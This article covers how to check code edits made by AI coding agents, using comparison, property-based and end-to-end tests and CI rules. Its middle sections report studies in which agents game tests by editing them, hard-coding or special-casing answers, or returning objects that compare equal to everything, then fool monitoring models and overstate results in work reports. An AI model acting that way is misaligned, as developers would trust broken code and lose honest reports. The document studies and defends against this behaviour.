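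The team then postponed modernisation and introduced a pass-or-fail check. According to CodeReport Global, the check compiled each reconstructed function with the original tools and compared the resulting bytes with those of the game. For references whose bytes can vary, it instead checked that they pointed to the same place. The team later moved the checks into CI.

By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. Heumann said the game was fully playable and estimated that the whole project had used 600 to 700 billion tokens.

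This example shows how a program can appear to work while much of its code is wrong. It is weaker evidence of how much the check helped, because the team also narrowed its goal and the agents had two more months. The 17% of functions that didn't match aren't necessarily faulty, since different bytes can do the same thing. A less strict check could run both versions of a function in a simulator and compare their results and use of memory.

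Most teams don't need byte-identical output. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that agents can use the same kind of check wherever old and new outputs can be compared, including in banks' batch jobs.

### Checking a rule on many inputs

Property-based testing doesn't need an old version. A developer writes a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates inputs and checks the rule on each one. In Python, the usual tool is a library called Hypothesis:

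```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 10))
def test_shares_add_up(total_cents, people):
    assert sum(split_bill(total_cents, people)) == total_cents
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, so the simplified version of `split_bill` would fail almost at once. The library then looks for a smaller input that still fails. The smallest is one cent split between two people, where the function returns 0 and 0.

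One rule is rarely enough. A function that charged the whole bill to the first person would pass this test. Under the requirement, the function must also return one share per person, and no two shares may differ by more than one cent. Together, the three rules allow only one answer, apart from the order of the shares. If k of n people pay s + 1 cents and the rest pay s, with k smaller than n, the total is ns + k, so s and k must be the quotient and remainder when the total is divided by n.

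Few real programs have rules that complete, but many have useful partial ones. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, lists four common kinds:

- A round trip returns to the start, so decoding an encoded message gives the original message.
- An invariant never changes, such as the total amount of money before and after a transfer.
- An idempotent operation has the same effect when it runs twice as when it runs once, which matters when a program retries a payment.
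- A fast version gives the same result as a simple one.

The test also needs to generate only valid inputs. `split_bill` would fail with a division error on a bill for zero people, but that failure would be a false alarm because the requirement doesn't cover that case.

#### What agents have found with property-based tests

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 examine 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, chose rules the code should follow, wrote tests for them and investigated the failures. It produced 984 bug reports.

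The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% both real and worth reporting. One function was supposed to split a dictionary into pieces, but returned the first piece repeatedly. A test that put the pieces back together exposed this. Each report cost $5.56 in model fees, which comes to about $10 per real bug and $17 per bug worth reporting. These estimates are probably too low, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring reports and the cost excludes reviewers' time.

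Some false alarms came from testing for reasonable rules that the program was not designed to follow. For example, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. It didn't, but the maintainers explained that this was intended because the function supports different calendars.

A newer experiment covers more kinds of software. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, used the same method with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH and the GCC and Clang compilers. They reported 180 bugs:

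| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had also reported the bug | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 68 |

Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the rest, the program returned a wrong result, which a test without an oracle would have missed. For example, the manual for the job scheduler cronie defines a setting that runs a job every second day from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared its output with cronie's list of upcoming runs, which wrongly included a Monday.

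The rejection rate is low because an agent removed likely false alarms and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. Before this filtering, only 9 of a separate sample of 30 failures were real bugs. An agent that changed the code to satisfy every failing rule would therefore often break working code.

A team can avoid much of this problem by running the new tests on the old code before the edit. The team can immediately use the tests that pass to check the edit. When a test fails, a person needs to decide whether the rule or the code is wrong.

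Passing tests also need checking. In one session on PyTorch, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Anyone who kept the test and ignored the report would have seen it pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude.

In the experiment, 78% of the tests checked a rule stated in the documentation, so the method may work less well on poorly documented code. It also doesn't replace tools built to find crashes. One such tool found 23 compiler crashes and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common.

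Both experiments looked for existing bugs in mature programs and didn't measure how many regressions the tests would stop while an agent edits the code. Maaz and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues that is closer to this situation. One model wrote code, and another wrote property-based tests from the task description. Feeding the test failures back to the first model improved its code more than working from example tests did.

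### Following a user's path

An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. For an online shop, it might create an account, add an item to the basket, pay and check the confirmation page. A restaurant app could calculate the shares correctly but charge the wrong card, and no test of `split_bill` would reveal that error.

*Day 12｜Claude 寫的程式通過單元測試，API 也接對了嗎？* (Marcus, 2026) describes a fault in a small order system built for teaching. Seven tests of the cancellation code passed, but the notification sent to another system indicated that the customer had not requested a refund. A test that starts the service, cancels an order and reads the notification can catch this. This single example doesn't show how common the fault is.

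Osmani would choose end-to-end tests if a team could have only one kind, because they are hard to pass with broken code. They can still miss faults, as they did in Art & Logic's payment system, especially on paths the tests don't cover.

They are also slower than other tests and more likely to fail by chance. If each test fails at random 1% of the time, a suite of 50 will reject a correct program in 39% of runs, compared with 5% for a suite of five. Osmani warns that unreliable tests teach an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code. A few tests of the most important paths are therefore better than many. Screenshots and a record of the failed step give the agent more information than a timeout message.

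### Types and static checks

A type checker reads the code without running it and verifies that each value is of the declared kind. Suppose the first line of the function declares that it returns a list of whole numbers:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
```

If an agent replaces `//` with `/`, which can produce fractions of a cent, the type checker reports an error on every run, without test inputs. But it accepts a call that swaps the total and the number of people, because both are whole numbers. Separate types for amounts of money and numbers of people would let it catch that mistake too.

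The simplified `split_bill` passes either way, since 33, 33, 33 is a list of whole numbers. Programs that compile can often be wrong. CodeReport Global cites an April 2026 experiment on decompilation in which 99% to 100% of the programs compiled, but only 32% to 42% passed a test that ran them again. Giving the model feedback from running the code raised the pass rate to between 43% and 50%.

### When the behaviour is supposed to change

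Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a 10% tip to the bill. Tests can still compare the new version's results with the old version's when the tip is zero, because `split_bill` should return the same shares as before. With a tip, the old answers no longer apply, and the rule about the total must now require the shares to add up to the bill plus the tip.

Comparing the two versions can also fail to reveal a missing feature. In some of assay's experiments, the behaviour removed from the rewrite was a new fix that the old code had never contained, so the comparison wouldn't have shown that it was missing. Agents restored it in none of 23 sessions.

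General rules also leave some of the new behaviour undecided. Ten percent of 105 cents is 10.5 cents, and the shares can add up correctly whether the program rounds the tip to 10 cents or 11. Someone has to choose how to round before a test can check the answer.

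## Do agents change or game the tests that judge them?

Tests constrain a coding agent only if it can't get around them. An agent told to make a test suite pass can fix the code, fit the code to those particular tests, or change the tests. The last two make the suite pass but leave the fault in place. In a 2025 experiment designed to tempt it to game the tests, one leading model did so in about three quarters of the tasks. Several newer models do it far less, but at least one recent model still does it often. Clear instructions and a way to report a faulty test prevent much of it.

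Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent changes or games the tests that judge it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several kinds, including changing a test's expected results, changing the software that runs the tests, and writing code that works only for the tests the agent can see. Locking the test files doesn't prevent the last kind. Claude's C compiler seems to be a similar case, since it hard-coded parts of the system headers.

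### Tests that no correct program can pass

Gaming is usually hard to prove, because a program that passes the tests and fails elsewhere may contain an honest mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this problem by making tests contradict the task description. A correct program then always fails, so an agent can pass only by setting the description aside. For `split_bill`, a "one-off" change would alter one expected answer:

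```python
assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 31]
```

A "conflicting" change would add this assertion and keep the original one, so that the same bill needs two different answers.

The researchers used a model to make both kinds of change to 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short competition problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any changed test that the developers' own fix could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions. In the prompt, the researchers told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

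GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models gamed the short problems much less, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally gamed more, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also gamed tasks more often when the original versions were easy, perhaps because an agent needs to understand the code before it can find a shortcut.

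On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases that passed. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and instead wrote code that passed them illegitimately.

These rates don't describe ordinary work, because honest work could never pass these tests.

### Problems that agents can solve

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured test gaming on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nine of which had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Three commercial agents attempted each problem once, with ten minutes and full access to the test files. The table counts attempts in which an agent hard-coded answers or altered the tests. It leaves out a few in which Gemini deleted a test file after its solution had passed.

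| Agent and model | Gamed, sound tests | Gamed, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 1 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

Attempts with faulty tests made up 6% of the total but included 9 of the 14 cases of gaming. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large: agents gamed the tests in 33% of the attempts with faulty tests and 1% of the others. A team could therefore reduce gaming by repairing its tests, whichever agent it uses.

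The table also leaves out partial solutions, such as programs that solve small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code submitted these for 21% of the problems with sound tests. They could be an honest best effort, but they would still mislead a developer who saw only that the tests passed. *SpecBench* (2026) attributes gaming in larger programs to poor design, such as features built in isolation from one another, rather than to tampering with tests. This kind of gaming is even harder to distinguish from ordinary bad work.

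### What newer models do

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models on the short impossible problems in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because the two experiments gave agents different tools and allowed different numbers of submissions.

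Every passing program in Ghosh's experiment contained a special case for the altered test. Of the 55 programs, 16 had it in their first draft, before the agent had run any test. The number of failed test runs beforehand didn't predict which agents would game the test.

Anthropic's tests also show less gaming by some newer models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that their rate of successful cheating in training environments was at or near the lowest of any recent model. When an answer had leaked into the coding environment, Mythos 5.1 was about as likely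 as earlier models to use it without telling the user, but much less likely than Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger change on a related task. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible security challenges, with a forbidden shortcut available outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra solved 1.3% of the challenges legitimately. The challenges were not software tests, and OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero here doesn't show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

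Agents can also pass tests by looking up an existing fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a Cursor audit which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell sharply when Cursor cut off access to the project's history and restricted the internet. Looking up fixes inflates benchmark scores but matters less for a new bug, which has no published fix to find.

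### When the test is wrong

Suppose a developer asks an agent to restore the missing cent in `split_bill`, but the suite still contains `test_uneven_bill`, which expects 33, 33, 33. The agent would be gaming the test if it left the fault in place to make the test pass. It could instead dispute the test honestly by fixing the code, leaving the test failing and correctly telling the developer that the test contradicts the requirement.

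The agent could also fix the code and correct the test without reporting the test change. The final program is right, but nobody has had a chance to check the agent's judgment. Gabor and colleagues consider it reasonable to call such a repair harmless or even desirable, so a count of edited tests can include correct fixes as well as cheating.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight models on the nine faulty problems from *EvilGenie*. In its four main conditions, models edited test files in 95 runs. Gomez counted all 95 as gaming because the models had altered the tests, even though in 70 of them the models also submitted a correct solution, according to separate checks that didn't rely on the faulty tests.

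Faulty tests are common enough that agents encounter them in practice, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench tasks showed. But an agent's claim that a test is wrong is weak evidence, since an agent gaming the test could make the same claim. *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes an agent that declared tests wrong seven times in a single build. The agent had written both the code and the tests, so neither was an independent check on the other.

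A second model checking for cheating may also fail to recognize it. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer one. The agent did what the test required and cited backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

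Agents often notice a conflict and don't report it. Across Gomez's 1,800 runs, models expressed a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in the submitted solution only 12% of the time. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned their special cases while working, in 52 runs that contained one. When Ghosh then asked for a final report covering anything the user should know, the models admitted the special case for all 55 programs that had one. Asking for a report takes little effort, though agents might be less candid if training rewarded them for favourable reports.

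### Limiting access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them, but it did not stop agents from writing code to suit the tests.

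Evaluators can instead run hidden tests after the agent has finished, while leaving other tests visible, but hidden tests don't clearly identify gaming. In *EvilGenie*, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were gaming, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions also passed the hidden tests.

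Allowing agents several submissions, with feedback from failed ones, raised average success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

### Clearer instructions

The wording of the prompt can affect cheating more than access to the tests does. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The strict prompt lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect success on the original problems. The effect on cheating was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

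Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and compared the results on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Added instruction | Tasks gamed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each notice, compared with 29 without one, but 30 tasks are too few to reveal anything except a large drop in performance. The most effective sentence didn't mention monitoring, so the risk of detection probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Ghosh also gave the model a tool falsely described as unrecorded, and the model didn't shift any of its remaining gaming to that tool.

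### A way to report the problem

An agent that can't finish a task honestly needs another acceptable way to end it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Success on the original tasks fell slightly.

Gomez tested a reporting tool and a written policy against gaming, separately and together, with 360 runs in each condition:

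| What the agent received | Runs with gaming | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | no tool |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% | no tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | no tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The share of correct solutions rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 52.5%, and the cost barely changed. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect.

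The starting rate of 23.6% is higher than a typical model's because Gomez excluded six models that rarely gamed the tests. The tool's instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming, so some of the tool's effect may come from that advice. Agents had the tool only on problems with faulty tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would report a sound test as broken. This limitation matters more to a working team, because each false report would take up somebody's time.

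### Changes in training

Developers can also try to train the behaviour out of a model. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions while training GPT-6 Astra, and did not build training tasks to match its security test. Anthropic found that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login details, and that related behaviour had spread to environments outside the training set. It removed the affected environments from future training runs.

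Even a small amount of bad training data may lead to gaming. *SpecBench* cites research by Khalifa and colleagues in which including 1% cheating examples in a first stage of training led to severe gaming after a later stage. The companies' newer models may have improved because of better training, but they also differ from earlier models in many other ways, and neither system card isolates the effect of the training changes.

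## How should a test suite constrain an agent's edits?

Even when an agent doesn't game its tests, a team has to decide which of the agent's edits to accept. Eight rules address the failures found in experiments and case reports. Researchers have tested parts of some rules, while others are based on practice, and no experiment has compared working with all eight to working without them.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | State of the evidence |
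|---|---|---|
| Name the authoritative tests and who may change them | The agent edits a test to make it pass | Tested on benchmark tasks |
| Block any edit that makes a passing test fail | New work breaks old behaviour | The need is measured, the block is practice |
| Separate changes to tests from changes to code | One misreading shapes both the code and its test | Practice |
| Keep some tests held out | The code fits only the tests the agent can see | Tested as a measurement, not as a merge rule |
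| Require a bug-fix test to fail on the old code and pass on the new | The test never exercises the bug | Tested inside a search for patches, with a small model |
| Accept only CI results for the exact version proposed | Results are out of date or exaggerated | The need is measured, the rule is practice |
| Repair flaky tests or set them aside | Reruns turn real failures into passes | One large case study of a related problem |
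| Let the agent dispute a test | The agent must game a wrong test or fail | Tested in two experiments |

### Naming the tests that bind the agent

A team can make a test authoritative once someone has checked its expected answer against a requirement, and can name the people who may change it. Recorded outputs and tests that an agent has just written can still run, but without that authority. The team should also protect the CI configuration, because otherwise an agent could bypass a test by removing it from the run.

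An instruction file is weak protection. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file of rules and used hidden tests to score their work on small web services. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. On these tasks, a rule to do exactly what the task asked conflicted with a rule to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request. Codex followed the rule about keys, but the hidden tests checked for the behaviour the task specified.

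Dhuri also placed a filter in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, and the filter blocked them all. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, none of the unfiltered runs included the rules file, so the study can't show whether the file restrained the agents.

A similar gate can protect the tests. In the read-only condition of *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues restored any test files the agent had changed, then scored its work. A CI service can do the same by copying the authoritative tests from the main branch before each run. Editing the tests then gains the agent nothing, but it can still cheat in other ways. In the same experiment, some programs returned an object that Python treats as equal to everything, and others counted how often a test had called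 them and changed their answers accordingly.

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a framework from the software company Databricks that enforces test rules in code the agent can't bypass. Hartman presents the framework's benefits as a hypothesis to test, not a result.

### Blocking edits that break a passing test

Cuadron and Gupta found that, for all but one model, the most common cause of failed requests was the agent breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. Agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. A rule that rejects edits that cause new test failures stops such an edit before anything builds on it, provided a test covers the behaviour.

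CI runs the test suite before and after each edit and rejects the edit if a test that passed before now fails. Tests that were already failing don't block the edit. If the request is meant to change the code's behaviour, the owner updates the test before the agent edits the code to pass it.

The C compiler project added a CI gate late and gave no before-and-after figures for it. The nearest experimental evidence is that agents completed more chains of requests when they learned that a check had failed.

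### Telling the agent which tests are at risk

An agent can avoid some rejected edits by running the relevant tests before it submits. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, describe a tool that finds those tests. It reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of files, functions, classes and tests, with links for calls, imports and inheritance. When a file changes, the tool scores each test by how closely the graph connects it to the change:

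score = 0.7 × weight of the connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test that directly exercises the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, so it scores about 0.97. A test that reaches the code through other functions scores about 0.66, and one that only imports the file scores about 0.49. The agent receives a text file that maps source files to tests, along with instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

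Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. A broken test here is one that should have kept passing but failed after the agent's patch.

| | Default prompt | Instructions to write tests first | Those instructions and the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
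| Broken tests | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Share of patches that broke something | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map cut the number of broken tests by 72%, while the instructions alone raised it by 42%. Alonso and colleagues conclude that a small model does better when told which tests to check than when given a procedure to follow. They suggest that the long instructions crowded out information about the project and encouraged more ambitious edits.

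The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. Roughly a third of patches caused a regression in each condition, 26 with the default prompt and 25 with the map, so the map didn't make a patch less likely to cause one.

Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one, from the astronomy library Astropy, the default patch broke all 322 tests and the patch made with the map broke 12. On the other, the default patch broke all 80 tests, and the agent with the map produced an empty patch, which can't break anything. Without these two tasks, the default patches broke 160 tests (1.8% of those run) and the patches made with the map broke 143 (1.7%).

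The rise to 799 broken tests depends just as heavily on a few tasks. On three Django tasks, the agent with test-first instructions broke all 603 tests. With the default prompt, the agent produced no patch for two of those tasks. Excluding these three tasks and the two from Astropy, the agent broke 156 tests with the default prompt, 112 with the test-first instructions, and 143 with the map. Dropping tasks after seeing their results is not a valid way to rank the methods, but it shows that these five tasks decided the ranking.

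Alonso and colleagues reply that a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test. That is often true, but 322 failures can also come from one mistake, such as a file that no longer loads. Any CI gate would reject such a patch, and the edits most likely to get past a gate are those that break very little.

They ran each condition once and did no significance tests. In a second experiment, with 25 tasks and a different small model, the map raised the number of tasks solved from six to eight. Neither group broke a test, so that experiment provides no further evidence about regressions.

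*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) also contradicts a general warning against writing tests first. Two agents using the MiniMax M3 model built 20 web applications, and every test-driven strategy beat its baseline, although wrong test verdicts sometimes led an agent to make needless repairs. The TDAD experiment is therefore a reason to tell agents which tests matter, but it is weak evidence about how many regressions this prevents.

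#### What selection leaves out

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a bug report to select tests before anyone knows which code will change. A model predicts which functions caused the bug and picks test files likely to be relevant. The paper's tool, TestPrune, then measures which lines each test runs and keeps a small set of tests that covers the suspected functions.

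The selected test sets were on average over 1,000 times smaller than the full suites. Two agents that used them solved 8.0% to 9.4% more issues in relative terms, and the average cost per issue fell by 8% to 23%. But the selected tests covered only 71% of the faulty lines that the full suites covered. Selection also focuses on the code the agent plans to change, while many regressions occur elsewhere. Selected tests are therefore useful for feedback while the agent works, but the decision to accept an edit should be based on the full suite.

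### Separating changes to tests from changes to code

An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same mistake into the code and its test, and both then go into the project together. If the test must be submitted as a separate change, someone who didn't write the code can check the test's expected result against the requirement.

Applying this rule strictly would disrupt a lot of work. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents in Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed code, 49.6% also changed tests. Across the whole set, 1,983 added tests and 1,500 modified existing ones. A milder rule would let agents submit new tests alongside code, but those tests would not be authoritative until somebody approved them. Only changes to authoritative tests would need separate approval.

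Agents don't seem to alter tests unusually often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared merged pull requests of the same size from 391 Java repositories. The odds that a pull request modified a test were 24% to 30% lower when an agent had taken part, and the odds that it deleted one were 23% to 49% lower. But merged pull requests leave out changes that reviewers rejected, and the counts don't show whether the changes were right. None of these studies measures whether separate approval reduces faults.

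### Keeping some tests held out

*SpecBench* shows how much a visible test suite can miss in large programs. Agents worked on 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, and could run tests that checked each feature alone. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required the program to support. For a database, the visible tests joined two tables in one query and grouped rows in another, while a hidden test might do both in the same query.

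Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The hidden pass rate was at most 21 points lower on programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, but the gap reached 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it may be honest mistakes. For a team deciding whether to merge, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests didn't reveal the failures.

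Held-out tests have to run where the agent can't read them. Cuadron and Gupta ran theirs in a separate container that received only the code the agent had committed. If the agent sees the details of a failure, that test is no longer held out, and the team needs a new one to replace it. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding every test made agents solve fewer tasks, so most tests should stay visible.

The hidden tests must also run the product that the user asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a library. When they had access to the tests, they passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. A test that imports the library directly would expose this problem, but more tests of the demonstration wouldn't.

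### Checking a bug-fix test on the old code

A test that passes both before and after a bug fix never exercised the bug. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, built this check into a search for patches. A small Qwen model wrote a test to reproduce the reported bug, and the system ran it with and without the patch. If the test passed both times, it scored zero and the system stopped searching in that part of the code. A test that failed without the patch and passed with it scored high, and higher still if it ran the changed lines and the project's own tests still passed.

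The search solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in about half as many steps as eight separate attempts, which solved 46.8%. Without the comparison between old and new code, it solved 47.4%, so nearly all the gain depended on that check. Nobody has measured the effect of using the same check to decide whether to merge a patch, rather than to find one.

The check shows that the patch changed what the test measures, but the new behaviour can still be wrong. On a fixed collection of patches, the model's tests accepted 30% of the wrong ones and rejected 32% of the correct ones. Its typical test contained no assertions. After Mohsin and colleagues trained the model to write tests that detect deliberately faulty patches, these rates fell to 12.6% and 20%.

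*Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) proposes running every new AI-written test on the old code to guard against tests that enforce faults, but this check can instead approve such tests. For example, an agent might simplify `split_bill` and submit `test_uneven_bill`, which expects 33, 33, 33. The test fails on the correct old version and passes on the faulty new one, as the proposal requires. The rule works only when the old behaviour is known to be wrong and the expected answer comes from the bug report.

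Tests of behaviour that should stay the same have to pass on the old code, so they need a different check. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, runs such tests on the working program, where they must pass, and again with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing, where they must fail. Mutants are a stricter check than a stub, just as they are stricter than a dummy program.

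### Trusting only CI's result for the exact version

An agent's report that the tests passed may be about the wrong tests or the wrong code. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex reported success with all of its own tests passing in 11 of 36 steps where fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in agents' work reports overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, an agent's code passed 225 tests and the agent announced that it was done, but it had pushed the work to a different branch from the one in the pull request.

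Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, describes two similar failures from building a social app. In one, the agent claimed that the local tests had passed when the only recent run came from another branch. In the other, CI had passed on an old base, and the change failed once it was merged. Meiklejohn added scripts that block code from being submitted if the tests haven't run since the last commit or if the branch is behind main.

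The second failure can happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose one agent renames `split_bill` to `divide_bill` while another adds a page that calls `split_bill`. Each change passes the tests on its own, but the merged program crashes. CI therefore has to test the code that would result from the merge, and test it again if the main branch changes. This is established practice. The evidence here shows why a team needs it but doesn't measure how many faults it prevents.

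### Repairing flaky tests

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. The usual response is to rerun a failed test, which takes a lot of resources on a large project, according to *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026). The CI service for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the failure doesn't block the build.

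CI still catches a fault that makes the test fail every time, but it may miss an intermittent one, such as a timing error that reaches only some users. If a fault makes the test fail in 90% of runs, all six runs fail, and CI blocks the fault, only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At a 50% failure rate, CI blocks it less than 2% of the time.

Ignoring flaky tests would be worse. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,000 Chromium builds. Tests that had been flaky at some other time found more than a third of the regression faults. Tools that predict flaky tests were 99.2% precise, yet a team that followed them would have dismissed about 76% of the failures that revealed faults. The study counted a failure as a fault only if every rerun failed, so it can't show how many intermittent faults the reruns hid.

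A team should therefore repair flaky tests where it can. It can keep running any tests it sets aside and investigate when their failures become consistent. Agents may add to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that a static check flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky more often than people's, at an average rate of 0.435 compared with 0.301, though a flag doesn't prove that a test is flaky. Agents also used random values and files more often.

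### Letting the agent dispute a test

If an authoritative test is wrong and the agent can't change it, an honest agent will fail it. Letting agents report the problem greatly reduced gaming of tests in two experiments, though much less for some models than for others.

The need will grow as agents write more of the tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote programs to check software against a written specification. None wrote a faithful check for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification.

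Disputing a test shouldn't disable it, because an agent could then get past any test by objecting to it. The agent should leave the test failing and quote the requirement that the test contradicts. The owner can then correct the test in a separate change, and CI runs again. This procedure is an inference from the experiments, which tested reporting but not how people resolve the reports.

### The lost cent under these rules

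The simplified `split_bill` shows how much the rules depend on the tests. Suppose the agent submits that edit twice, once with the two original tests and again after somebody adds a test that the shares of 100 cents add up to 100.

| Rule | Two original tests | With the test of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tests | No effect | Keeps the agent from weakening the new test |
| Block newly failing tests | Both tests pass, so the edit goes through | Stops the edit |
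| Separate test changes | No effect unless the agent also submits a test | The same |
| Held-out tests | Stop the edit only if one splits a bill unevenly | The same |
| Fail on old code, pass on new | Doesn't apply, because this isn't a bug fix | The same |
| CI on the exact version | Correctly reports that both tests passed | Correctly reports the failure |
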